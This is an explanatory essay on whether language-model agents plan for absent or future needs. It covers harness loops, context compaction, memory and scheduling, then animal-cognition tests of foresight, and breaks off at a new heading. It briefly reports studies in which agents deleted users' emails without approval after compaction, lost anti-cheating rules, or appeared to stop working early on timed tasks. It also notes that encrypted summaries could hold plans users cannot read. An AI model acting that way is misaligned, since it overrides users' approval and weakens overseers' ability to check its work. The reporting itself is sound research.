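# Detached and long-horizon planning in language-model agents

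## How a language-model agent plans, and what it would mean for a plan to be detached

Planning is working out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the actions. It reads a task, acts through software tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished. Companies now give such agents jobs that last hours or days. Detached planning is planning for something outside the planner's present situation, such as a need that will arise only next week or a matter unrelated to the current task. The term comes from cognitive science, where a representation is called cued if something in the present situation triggers it and detached if nothing there does. Researchers disagree about whether language-model agents can plan in this way, partly because of how the agents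 work.

Suppose an engineer gives an agent two instructions on Monday: renew the company website's security certificate on Friday, and migrate the customer database to a new system in the meantime. A security certificate is a file that lets a web browser confirm it has reached the genuine site. It expires on a fixed date, after which browsers warn visitors away. The database work fills the week and gives the agent no reason to think about certificates. If the site has a new certificate on Friday evening, did the agent plan ahead?

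*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the state each action leads to, a starting state s_init and a set of goal states G. A plan is a sequence of actions (a_0, …, a_{n−1}) for which s_0 = s_init, each s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i), and the last state s_n belongs to G. In the example, the day of the week is part of the state, and waiting is one of the actions. The definition doesn't specify whether the planner works out the whole sequence beforehand or finds each action as it goes, or what brings the goal to the planner's attention, and both matter for detachment.

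### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a program around it, called the harness. The model is a mathematical function with billions of numerical settings, called weights, which are set by training and do not change while the agent works. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. The model produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the lengthened text.

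*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns this function into something that acts. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details of the computer, and the user's request. The model then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. Models also write out reasoning before they act, and Codex keeps that reasoning in the context.

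Every new call therefore contains the previous context plus whatever has just happened. On Monday afternoon, after thousands of lines of database output, the agent still rereads the sentence about Friday at each step. Unlike a person keeping an errand in mind all week, the agent doesn't rely on memory, because it has the errand in writing for as long as the sentence stays in the context.

### Where an agent can keep a plan

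A plan can exist briefly in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the input text to the next token. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning implicit when it happens in these activations and explicit when the model writes it out. They build on an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. Activations representing "rabbit" were present before the second line began, and when the experimenters suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

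Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use similar criteria for "latent planning" in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and must also shape the words before it, as when a model planning to write "accountant" writes "an" rather than "a". They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and even the large ones seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

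Activations can outlast the step that produced them. The software stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, and the model uses them for every later token (*Cartridges*, 2025). *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested whether models compute anything at one token purely for later use, or whether results that help now also happen to help later. On ordinary text, the experiments pointed more to the second explanation, although preparation for later tokens increased with model size. The model computes the cache from the tokens in its context, so in the certificate example, the cached results for the sentence about Friday are lost when that sentence leaves the context.

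A plan written in the context is easier to inspect. Codex has a built-in tool that the model uses to write and revise a list of steps, and Friday's renewal could be the last item on that list. But every model has a maximum context length, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that recall gets worse as the context grows, well before the limit.

Near the limit, the harness uses compaction. The model writes a summary, the harness discards the original text, and the work continues from the summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that Codex has used to have the model write a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The summary is meant to cover progress, constraints, user preferences and what remains to be done. A week of database work could involve many compactions,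 and every summary has to include the sentence about Friday.

Many sentences in an agent's context are lost during compaction, when a summary replaces earlier text. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating that appeared only in their context. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. More frequent compaction barely changed the scores of the two models with million-token contexts, which the team attributes to agents rereading their own files. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

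In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but take no action until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction. Across a wider set of tests, mostly with smaller open models, summaries kept only 17% of such standing instructions. A separate step that extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary raised that share above 90%.

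Neither team tested a postponed errand. The Codex instruction explicitly calls for work still to do, which includes the renewal, so a summary may be more likely to keep it than a prohibition. But the renewal is unrelated to the database, and a summariser that concentrates on the current job could easily leave it out. Bolin also describes a newer form of compaction whose output includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. A plan could survive there without the user being able to read it.

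External memory, meaning notes, files or databases that the agent can write and read outside its context, does not depend on the summary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session by loading a file of standing instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users to put lasting rules in the instruction file because compaction can lose them. In Anthropic's account, an agent playing Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of game steps, read them back after its context was emptied, and resumed training sessions that lasted hours. A note has no effect until something brings it into the context, so an agent that writes "renew certificate Friday" in a file and never opens the file again has lost that plan.

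### Waiting until Friday

A model does not run between calls. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model as alternating between an active state, in which it generates text, and a standby state, in which it waits for input. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) add in *AgentTime* that a model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. When they removed time cues from records of finished runs, three agents' typical error in estimating how long the work had taken grew by a factor of 1.9 to 5. If the agent finishes the migration on Wednesday and stops, nothing inside it will restart it on Friday.

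A timer or scheduler has to restart the agent at the later time. In Claude Code, the agent can set a one-time reminder within a session, and the harness inserts the saved prompt at the chosen minute, or as soon as the agent is free. According to Anthropic, the reminder fires only while the program is running, and it is not restored if the user reopens the session after the set time. A scheduled cloud task is more robust because it starts a new session on a remote machine at a set time, from a stored prompt. The new session contains none of the original conversation, so Anthropic tells users to make the prompt self-contained. The documentation also warns that "Succeeded" in the task's history means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the work itself may not have been done.

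### Three senses of "detached"

A plan is detached from the present input if it concerns something that the input neither contains nor suggests. It is detached from the current task if it serves some other purpose, and from the present time if it prepares for a later need. A plan can be detached in any one of these ways without the other two, as examples from the week of the migration show.

| What the agent does | Detached from the input? | Detached from the task? | Detached from the present time? |
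|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a check for garbled names in the copy now running, though no text hints at the problem | Yes | No | No |
| Breaks off to plan an urgent website repair that the engineer has just requested | No | Yes | No |
| Prepares Thursday's switch to the new database, following a written schedule | No | No | Yes |
| Reads Monday's instruction in its context and sets a timer for the renewal | No | Yes | Yes |
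| Works out, with no instruction or note, that the certificate must be close to expiry, and plans a renewal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The input column is ambiguous if, on Wednesday, Monday's sentence is still in the context but a hundred thousand tokens back. The sentence could count as present, because the model reads it at every step, or as absent, because nothing recent refers to it. Rival views of agent planning disagree partly about which of these is right.

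In one case, we can tell from how an agent is built that it has lost an intention. Suppose only one of two copies of the same agent received the instruction about Friday, but after several compactions both have identical contexts and external memory. Because their weights are also identical, every possible next token has the same probability in both, so an intention about Friday can't remain in one copy and be missing from the other. Either copy might still think of the certificate because it knows that websites need them, but this would be a new idea, not a remembered intention.

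### Long tasks and long plans

A task can take a long time without requiring a long plan. Aghzal and colleagues define long-horizon planning as making decisions with distant outcomes in mind, whereas a short-horizon planner reacts to immediate feedback. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent spends nearly all of that time waiting, and many of its short bursts of action can simply respond to the latest message.

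An agent migrating a database might move 400 tables one after another, fixing each error as it appears, and work all week without looking past the next table. Choosing a date format on Monday because a report will need it in December takes only a minute, but it requires looking months ahead.

Running time is even weaker evidence of planning. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for set periods, and in 14 of 158 reviewed runs GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. The much-cited time horizons of AI models measure how long a task takes a skilled human, rather than running time or planning.

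### What a renewed certificate would show

Suppose the certificate has been renewed by Friday evening. A calendar reminder could account for most of that result. If the engineer sets one for nine o'clock on Friday and its text goes to the agent, the agent only has to follow a short instruction when it arrives. It does not have to plan anything during the four days and the unrelated job that come before. A timed script could renew the certificate without a language model. The agent's actions before Friday are therefore much better evidence of planning than the renewal itself.

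A step that the agent takes early in the week but that is useful only on Friday would be evidence that its plan is detached from the present time. Setting its own timer is modest evidence, because the instruction named the day. Checking on Tuesday that its password for the certificate provider will still work on Friday is stronger evidence, because the agent must have considered what the renewal will require.

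A plan detached from the task would affect how the agent runs the migration. Suppose the migration shuts down an old server on Thursday, and renewing the certificate requires a key that exists only on that server. An agent that copies the key first has taken the certificate into account while working on something else. The calendar reminder would not save the key, because it has no effect until it fires, and by then the key is gone.

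Detachment from the input is the hardest to demonstrate. An experimenter would have to remove the instruction, the notes, the timer and every other mention of certificates, then see whether the agent still brought up the certificate. Alternatively, the experimenter could leave Monday's sentence far back in the context and look for signs of the certificate in the model's activations while it works through database text. Whether a positive result would count as detachment depends on how one defines the present input. A calendar reminder cannot provide evidence of detachment from the input because it puts the missing cue back into the context.

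## How cognitive science separates detached thought from response to cues

Deciding what counts as a cue is an old problem in the study of animal minds. A cat waiting outside a mouse hole seems to be thinking about a mouse it can't see, but the sight of the hole may be all that keeps the mouse in mind. Gärdenfors (1995) proposed a vocabulary for such cases in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, and psychologists have spent decades looking for experiments that would distinguish cued from detached representations.

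### Cued and detached representations

Gärdenfors uses the word "representation" for whatever an animal adds to the information from its senses. He doubts that a snake represents the mouse it hunts, because it uses one sense at a time and never combines information from them. It strikes by sight or heat, follows the wounded mouse by smell, and finds the head by touch before swallowing. Even if the mouse dies in full view, the snake follows the scent trail to reach it. A cat does combine sight, hearing and smell, and when a mouse runs behind a curtain, the cat expects it to come out on the other side.

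The cat at the mouse hole has a cued representation. So does an animal that responds to a signal after a delay, because Gärdenfors also counts triggers from the recent past as cues. The main example of a detached representation comes from a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves, returns and fishes for termites with the stick. The chimpanzee has no stick in front of it when it sets off, so Gärdenfors concludes that it has a detached representation of a stick and its use.

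The chimpanzee had just been looking at the hill, though, and if termite hills remind an experienced chimpanzee of sticks, then its thought was strictly a cued one. Gärdenfors accepts that detachment comes in degrees. *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals* (Danón, 2022) describes a clearer case. Observers in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of the Congo, recorded chimpanzees arriving at termite nests with tools they had made before the nests were in sight, including a puncturing stick to open the ground and a fishing stick to draw the termites out.

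In *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, Brinck and Gärdenfors count a representation of something present as detached if it could have been active without that thing. By this standard, a chimpanzee's thought of a stick isn't cued, even if the chimpanzee is looking at a termite hill, as long as it could also have had the thought elsewhere.

They also divide detached representations by whether the representation depends on an external referent, a real thing that it is about. A rat in a distant corner of a maze it knows can represent where the food is. This representation is referent-dependent because the food's location is real and the rat has been there. Gärdenfors suggests testing for such inner maps by removing a barrier and seeing whether the animal takes the new shortcut. The chimpanzee's representation of a stick is referent-independent because the stick doesn't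 exist until the chimpanzee makes it, and the chimpanzee may never find a suitable twig. Human fantasies about things that have never existed are clearer examples.

Detached representations are not enough for action, however, because a plan for a distant time has no effect unless the planner can connect it to the here and now. Brinck and Gärdenfors give the example of Liz Taylor, who has a dentist's appointment at noon on 1 April. To keep it, she must know that Liz Taylor is due at the dentist then, that she is Liz Taylor, and that today is 1 April.

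### Planning for present and future needs

Gärdenfors takes his definition of planning from the cognitive scientist Agneta Gulz. An animal plans if it represents a goal and a starting situation, and can generate a partially ordered set of its own actions that leads from start to goal. "Partially ordered" means that some steps must come before others, while the rest can be done in any order. The representations of the goal and the actions must be detached, because otherwise the animal has no choice about what to do.

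A plan can still serve a present need. The chimpanzee at the termite hill wants termites now, and Gärdenfors, again following Gulz, calls this immediate planning. Anticipatory planning serves a need that the planner doesn't feel yet, as when people start building a shelter in summer because the winter will be cold. To plan this way, people need a detached representation of their own future needs.

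If someone fills a squirrel's store of nuts, the squirrel goes on gathering until the urge passes. Gärdenfors therefore treats the behaviour as an instinct that involves no representation of winter, though it looks like anticipatory planning. In 1995 he found no evidence that any species except humans could plan for future needs. The experiments with birds and apes described below challenged that claim.

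### Stimulus independence and ways of combining concepts

Philosophers reached a similar distinction by asking what it takes to have a concept. A creature with the concept "hungry" should be able to use it in thoughts about itself, a rival or a particular dog. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, also asks whether the creature can use the concept when nothing in its surroundings prompts it, an ability called stimulus independence.

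Camp distinguishes two kinds of conceptual recombination. In the causal-counterfactual kind, a creature can combine its concepts in new ways only when a suitable stimulus is acting on it. It would think that the dog is hungry if it met the right evidence, but it can't raise the idea by itself. Full-blown recombination is self-generated, so the thinker can form the thought whatever is going on around it. Camp suggests that humans come close to the full-blown kind and that many animals are limited to the causal-counterfactual kind.

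Danón divides each kind in two. Suppose an animal has the concepts needed to think "there is a wolf in the valley".

- With narrow causal-counterfactual recombination, it can think this only while it perceives a wolf in the valley.
- With broad causal-counterfactual recombination, an indirect sign such as a fresh track is enough, and the thought can concern the past, the future or another place.
- With lean spontaneous recombination, it needs no sign at all, but it must have learned at some time that wolves come to the valley, or know it innately.
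- With robust spontaneous recombination, it can also think of things it has never met, such as a wolf up a tree.

Danón gives an animal example of both the narrow and the broad case. For the narrow case, avocets and stilts, which are shorebirds, attack egg-eating gulls more fiercely when they have eggs and chick-eating herons more fiercely when they have chicks. This suggests that they combine ideas about predators with ideas about particular dangers, but only when the predator is there. For the broad case, honeybees that watch a returning scout's waggle dance learn the direction and distance of food they can't perceive. They represent places well beyond the hive, but the dance triggers the representation.

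Danón's discussion of lean spontaneous recombination draws on an experiment by Martin-Ordas and colleagues. Great apes watched someone hide frozen juice, which they preferred, and a grape. The juice was still good after five minutes but had melted after an hour. The apes chose the juice after five minutes and the grape after an hour, although they had no perceptual cue to which food was still worth having. However, they did this by remembering rather than by inventing anything new.

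The example of robust recombination is a New Caledonian crow that Weir and colleagues studied in 2002. Two crows could choose between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away. After failing several times with the straight one, the female bent it into a hook and pulled up the bucket, and she did this again in most later trials. Four hand-reared rooks, a species that doesn't use tools in the wild, also made hooks from straight wire. Danón admits that such evidence is hard to get, since it requires knowing all of an animal's relevant past experience. New Caledonian crows do make hooks from plants in the wild, though by other methods.

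The two classifications measure different things, since a thought can be about something that doesn't exist yet and still rest entirely on past experience. Brinck and Gärdenfors count the chimpanzee's idea of a stick among the most detached representations, because no actual stick prompted it. Danón classes termite fishing as only lean, because chimpanzees in the wild have fished with sticks many times before.

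Danón deliberately leaves out internal stimuli such as hunger and thirst, which Camp included. On Camp's account, a creature with basic cognition can also think about whatever would satisfy its present hunger. The difference matters for planning because a hungry animal that travels a long way to a remembered feeding place may need no external cue, but its hunger could be prompting it at every step.

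### From controlling an action to imagining one

None of these distinctions explains how a creature that evolved to respond to its surroundings could come to think about anything else. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi (2009), in *Thinking as the control of imagination*, propose an explanation that begins with the control of ordinary movement. They start from a model of goal-directed action in which the actor uses an internal model, a mechanism that predicts an action's results.

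When a person reaches quickly for a cup, signals from the hand take time to arrive, so the brain does better if it predicts where the hand is about to be and corrects the movement accordingly. Because the prediction represents something that hasn't happened yet, it is already slightly detached from the present input. But it still belongs to an action in progress, and the brain checks it against the senses a moment later.

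In Pezzulo and Castelfranchi's account, evolution and development then put this predictive mechanism to a new use, which biologists call exaptation. If the brain can run the prediction while holding back the movement, the animal can compare reaching left with reaching right before doing either. It can also look several steps ahead by feeding each prediction into the next. Eventually, it can manipulate its representations before or instead of acting on the world, as an engineer can revise the drawing of a bridge without changing the bridge.

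Infants' understanding of hidden objects illustrates the stages. At first, a child keeps track of a hidden ball only through a continuous link with it. Later the child can think about that particular ball when it is absent, and eventually about a ball that no one has ever seen.

According to this account, detached thoughts can still be about something without a link to the senses because they take their content from predictions that once guided real actions. The need to act successfully also keeps them accurate. Gärdenfors notes that a monkey that imagines a branch where there is none is unlikely to survive long.

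If this is right, we should expect many intermediate cases, because predicting the next half-second and imagining next winter would be widely separated stages of the same development. The theory is about how detachment could arise, so we can't use it to determine how far detachment has developed in a given species. It is also compatible with a cue starting the whole process. An animal might simulate its route to a feeding place in great detail but begin only when it gets hungry.

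### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis and the spoon test

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that animals other than humans can't act on a need they don't have at the time. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, call disproving it the "gold standard" in research on animal planning. The reasoning is that someone who imagines tomorrow's hunger vividly enough will feel some of that motivation today, and so can act on it even after a full meal. The science journalist Milius illustrates the requirement with a cat waiting at a mouse hole. The cat is already hunting, so its patience doesn't count as planning for a future hunt.

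The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis coined the term "mental time travel" for re-experiencing past events and pre-experiencing future ones. They built on work by Endel Tulving, who distinguished episodic memory from general knowledge. In an example from *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, knowing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is general knowledge, while remembering the smell of a fig tree in a palace yard there is episodic memory. Tulving thought that only humans had episodic memory and the foresight that goes with it, and he proposed a test that could prove this wrong.

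Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, recount the Estonian children's story behind Tulving's spoon test. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, her favourite, but she can only watch because everyone must have their own spoon and she has none. The next evening she goes to bed clutching a spoon. Tulving wrote that an animal that did something comparable would "force the rejection" of the claim that mental time travel is uniquely human. According to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, to pass, the animal must get a tool ready in one place for use in another, with a specific future need in mind and without any current cue.

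The girl in bed can't see any pudding, so the change of place removes the external cue. The internal cue is harder to remove, since she may be longing for pudding as she picks up the spoon. Suddendorf considers removing this internal cue the greatest challenge in testing animals, because an animal that wants the reward now may prepare for that reason alone.

Suddendorf and Corballis also demand that experimenters test each animal only once on a given problem. Over many trials, an animal could learn by association that picking up a certain object pays off, and take it without any thought of the future. It could also apply a general rule, whereas Tulving's test requires the memory of a single event. Scarf and colleagues call the demand unrealistic, because no one can tell an ape about a new problem in advance, and the ape can hardly prepare for a test it has no reason to expect.

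### Scrub-jays and the hungry morning

In 2007, Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published an experiment on birds that comes close to meeting these demands. Western scrub-jays hide surplus nuts and come back for them later. Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* describes how the researchers introduced eight jays to two side rooms. Each jay spent the first two hours of each day in one room or the other. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. For the rest of the day, the birds could eat freely, but the food was powdered so that they couldn't store it.

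On the evening of the sixth day, the jays received whole pine nuts and could enter both rooms. It was their only chance to hide food during the experiment. They put about three times as many nuts in the room where they got no breakfast as in the other, according to National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*.

A second experiment tested whether the jays hid food in that room simply because they associated it with hunger. They got breakfast in both rooms, but a different food in each. In the evening, they preferred to hide in each room the food it had lacked. The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Milius at the time that these were the first results in any animal to "unambiguously" meet the criteria for planning.

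*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) examines the two remaining explanations. According to the mnemonic-association hypothesis, a bird learns when it recovers its food. A jay that finds a welcome nut remembers hiding it there and becomes more likely to hide one there again. This could explain several other jay studies, in which the birds hid and recovered food over several rounds, but not the breakfast experiments, because those birds had never recovered anything from the rooms before they chose where to hide the nuts.

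Shettleworth suggested the other explanation, compensatory caching. Jays may have a built-in tendency to store a food wherever they have previously found little of it. Spreading each kind of food widely would protect against a thief that raids only one kind. A jay with this tendency would store food in the room where it had received no breakfast, even if it had no idea of the next day.

Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which jays that plan would behave differently from jays that compensate by storing whichever food has been rarer in a room. Over nine days, nine Eurasian jays visited rooms A, B and C in a fixed rotation, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. If the first day brought peanuts in room A, that room would have offered peanuts twice and macadamias once by the end, and the tenth day would bring macadamias there. A jay planning for the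 tenth day would store peanuts in room A, to have both foods, while a compensating jay would store macadamias. A second experiment, with eight of the birds, used food and no food instead of two kinds of nut.

The jays did neither, and in both experiments an even spread across the rooms best fitted their stores. This somewhat weakens the support for both explanations, but it does not undermine the 2007 result. To predict the tenth day, a jay had to track two cycles of different lengths at once. A bird that failed at this could still expect another hungry morning after a simple, regular pattern. The 2007 study also tested a different species.

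Correia and colleagues, working with scrub-jays, and Cheke and Clayton, working with Eurasian jays, manipulated the birds' appetite for the food they were storing, which the breakfast experiments hadn't specifically done. Both studies used specific satiety, in which a bird that has just eaten a lot of one food temporarily loses interest in that food but not in others. The jays still preferred to store the food they were tired of if it was the one that would be missing later. On its face, they were acting for a need they didn't currently feel.

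But these experiments ran over several rounds, so after the first recovery the birds could have been repeating whatever had worked. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports a different objection to the scrub-jay study, raised by Suddendorf and Corballis. They argued that the jays had not anticipated a future desire, because the birds had shown no preference for storing the food that would become more desirable.

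It is still unclear whether jays represent a future need, because no single study rules out all the other explanations. In the breakfast experiments, the birds couldn't have learned from earlier caches, but they might have been following a built-in habit. The satiety experiments control for present appetite but don't rule out learning. The jays' choices do depend on what they have learned about particular rooms and foods, which sets them apart from Gärdenfors's squirrel.

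It is also unclear whether scrub-jays represent how far away a future event is. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, the birds hid food just as readily when they could recover it after 49 hours as when they could recover it after seven minutes. They may have found all the delays equally acceptable, or not represented them at all.

### Apes, ravens and tools for later

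Mulcahy and Call adapted the spoon test for apes in 2006. They taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus and gave each ape five minutes to choose from two suitable tools and six useless ones. The ape went to another room, and a keeper removed whatever it had left behind. An hour later the ape could return, and it could use the apparatus if it had brought a suitable tool.

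Scarf and colleagues list the results for three bonobos and three orangutans, each of which had 16 trials. The best ape, an orangutan called Dokana, succeeded in 94% of trials, and the worst succeeded in 13%. Scarf and colleagues calculate that an ape choosing and carrying objects at random would succeed about 13% of the time. Three of the six apes did reliably better than that.

But the apes could see the apparatus when they chose, so the sight of it may have prompted them to pick up the tool. Osvath and Osvath removed this cue in 2008. Two chimpanzees and an orangutan learned to suck fruit soup through a hose. They then chose among four objects in a room where they could not see the apparatus or the room it was in. After waiting about an hour, they brought the hose to the soup in 79% to 86% of trials. They did about equally well when one of the four objects was a grape they could have eaten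 at once.

Scarf and colleagues give three arguments against the associative explanation that the apes may have valued the hose more than a grape because they had come to associate it with soup during training. If the apes were learning by association, they should have performed more alike. Their scores should also have fallen over time, since the tool brought no food when they picked it up. Monkeys, which are good at learning associations, should have succeeded too, but six long-tailed macaques failed all 17 of their trials with a delay of only five minutes.

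The argument from individual differences is weak, because animals also differ in how fast they learn. Scarf and colleagues concede that the macaques may have failed because of something in the test situation. Chimpanzees also did badly in a study by Dufour and Sterck, where only three of ten ever succeeded in 17 trials, although chimpanzees in other studies had done well.

The trial-by-trial records are more informative. Both of the Osvaths' chimpanzees succeeded on the first trial, so rewards during the test can't explain that success, although their earlier training with the hose might. The bonobo Kuno in Mulcahy and Call's experiment failed the first six trials and then succeeded in seven of the next ten, as an animal would if it were learning during the test.

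Scarf and colleagues mainly argue that researchers should hold apes to the standard they apply to children. In one study they describe, children saw a box that opened only with a key of a certain shape. Fifteen minutes later, in another room, they could choose one of four keys to take back. About 65% of four-year-olds chose the right key, compared with 29% of three-year-olds, who did no better than chance. Psychologists generally took the older children's success as evidence of foresight, so Scarf and colleagues see no reason to deny foresight to apes that pass a similar test.

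This argument works only if the children's success shows foresight. Collaro, Barton and colleagues' *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel* describes an experiment by Dickerson and colleagues that puts this in doubt. Children chose between objects that had all brought them something good before, but only one would solve the upcoming problem. Those aged five and over chose correctly more often than chance, but three- and four-year-olds didn't. The four-year-olds who passed earlier tests may simply have picked the object with pleasant associations. Tests of apes need the same control, and offering a grape as the alternative to the tool doesn't provide it. A better alternative would be another tool that had previously earned them food but was useless for the upcoming task.

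Ravens, like jays, hide food, and critics can suspect that they have special instincts for doing so. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested ravens on tool use and on bartering tokens for food, with delays of up to 17 hours. The ravens succeeded, and Collaro and colleagues count corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, among the animals that have passed a spoon test. An instinct for hiding food can't explain why a raven keeps a tool, but the associative explanation remains possible because the birds had first learned that the tool and the token were worth something.

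### Testing without preparation

If training is the problem, researchers can ask animals about something they had no reason to remember. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) uses this approach to study memory, which Zentall believes evolved to serve planning. When people are asked what they ate last night, they usually have to think back to the meal, because they didn't memorise the answer for a test.

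Zentall and colleagues tested whether pigeons could answer an unexpected question about whether they had just been fed. They first trained the birds to peck a red light if they had just received food and a green one if they hadn't. The birds then learned a separate task, in which pecking at vertical lines brought food and pecking at horizontal lines didn't. On occasional trials, the red and green lights appeared without warning after this second task. The pigeons chose correctly more than 66% of the time, and more than 80% when the experimenters reversed the outcomes so that the food or its absence came as a surprise.

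The pigeons couldn't have prepared their answer during the second task, because that task had never led to the question before. A test of planning can use the same principle by giving an animal information that has no apparent use at the time, and only later a chance to prepare for something that requires it. The scrub-jay experiment did this with breakfasts, since during the six mornings the birds had no indication that they would ever be able to store food there.

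Even a perfect experiment of this kind could show only that an animal acts for an absent or future need, not whether it pictures itself in that situation, so this part of Tulving's idea would remain untested. *The Ape That Lived to Tell the Tale* notes that researchers have no agreed behavioural sign of the conscious experience that accompanies mental time travel in humans. Collaro and colleagues point out that many tests on people have the same limitation, because people can often give the right answer without reliving anything.

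### The criteria and what they rule out

- No external cue, present or recent, as Gärdenfors, Camp and Tulving require: rules out a reaction to something the animal sees or hears, such as choosing a tool while the apparatus is in view.
- Sensitivity to changed circumstances (Gärdenfors): rules out fixed instincts, like that of a squirrel that goes on gathering when its store is full.
- A need that differs from the present one (the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis): rules out immediate planning driven by current hunger, thirst or fear.
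- Preparation in one place for use in another (Tulving): rules out habits that the place of use itself sets off.
- A single test on a new problem (Suddendorf and Corballis): rules out learning from rewards during the test.
- Alternatives that have paid off equally well in the past (Dickerson and colleagues): rules out choosing an object only for its pleasant associations.
- An unexpected question about something learned incidentally (Zentall): rules out an answer that the animal prepared in advance.
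- A combination of ideas that the animal has never experienced (Danón, for robust recombination only): rules out the replay of a remembered solution.

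## Three views: bound to the prompt, detached within the model, detached only with external memory

Researchers can test whether an ape has a tool in mind by hiding the apparatus, but they can't remove every cue from a language model, because it needs text to produce any output. Some researchers conclude that an agent's planning is always a response to its prompt, however far ahead the agent seems to plan. Others argue that models represent absent and future things, and that these representations guide what the models write. A third group looks for planning in the whole agent, including its notes, its files and the text it writes to itself.

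We call these the prompt-bound view, the internal view and the whole-system view. Their defenders don't use these names, and most discuss detachment only as one part of agency, belief or thought in general.

### The prompt-bound view

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, urge developers to stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. They trace the trouble to four properties that agents inherit from their models:

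- Models are stateless, meaning that they keep no record of one call when they answer the next.
- They are stochastic, or partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.
- They are semantically sensitive, so a small change in wording can lead to a very different answer.
- They are linguistically intermediated. An agent never meets a server or a certificate, only text about one.

A planner has to stay the same long enough to carry out its plan, both within a run and across runs. Developers try to achieve this by adding notes and databases, but Perrier and Bennett reply that memory is "just another form of context". A file that mentions the certificate gives the model more text to read on Friday but doesn't change the model. Whether the intention survives then depends on how a person or program selects the text. When two agents run on the same model and share a memory store,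 it is also unclear whether there are two planners or one.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) is a conceptual framework, with no tasks or scores, for what a system would need to remain the same conversational partner over time. It has five requirements: memory that ranks facts by importance and places them in time, persistent goals, self-correction that lasts, stable opinions and style, and a stable role. A system has to meet all five at once, so one that remembers every fact but drops its goals under pressure doesn't count as a single agent over time.

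Goal persistence is the requirement closest to planning. A goal persists if it keeps its priority through changes of subject and breaks between sessions, until the system completes it, openly revises it or lets it expire. In people, control mechanisms in the brain protect long-term goals from distraction. Natangelo writes that language models "treat each turn as a fresh local optimization problem" and rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt.

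In one of Natangelo's examples, a user mentions a food allergy in the first session and asks for help with meals in the fifth. The system may have stored the allergy but not look it up unless the user mentions it again. Natangelo calls remembering by reinserting text "theatrical memory" and compares it to Korsakoff syndrome, a disorder in which people talk fluently but can't form lasting new memories. The comparison is only about function, not subjective experience.

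An agent's goal can carry over from one call to the next even though every call starts from the text alone. A satnav similarly recalculates the route from scratch after each wrong turn, but the destination stays the same because the address is part of every calculation. Natangelo sets a stricter requirement, that earlier commitments must constrain later behaviour "beyond what is reconstructible from the local prompt". An agent with a long context could meet this requirement if the local prompt is only the latest message, but if it is the whole context, no model with fixed weights could meet it, and we would learn nothing about behaviour from applying it. Natangelo thinks a stateless system is unlikely to meet the requirement but leaves the question open.

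### Can a model make a choice without writing it down?

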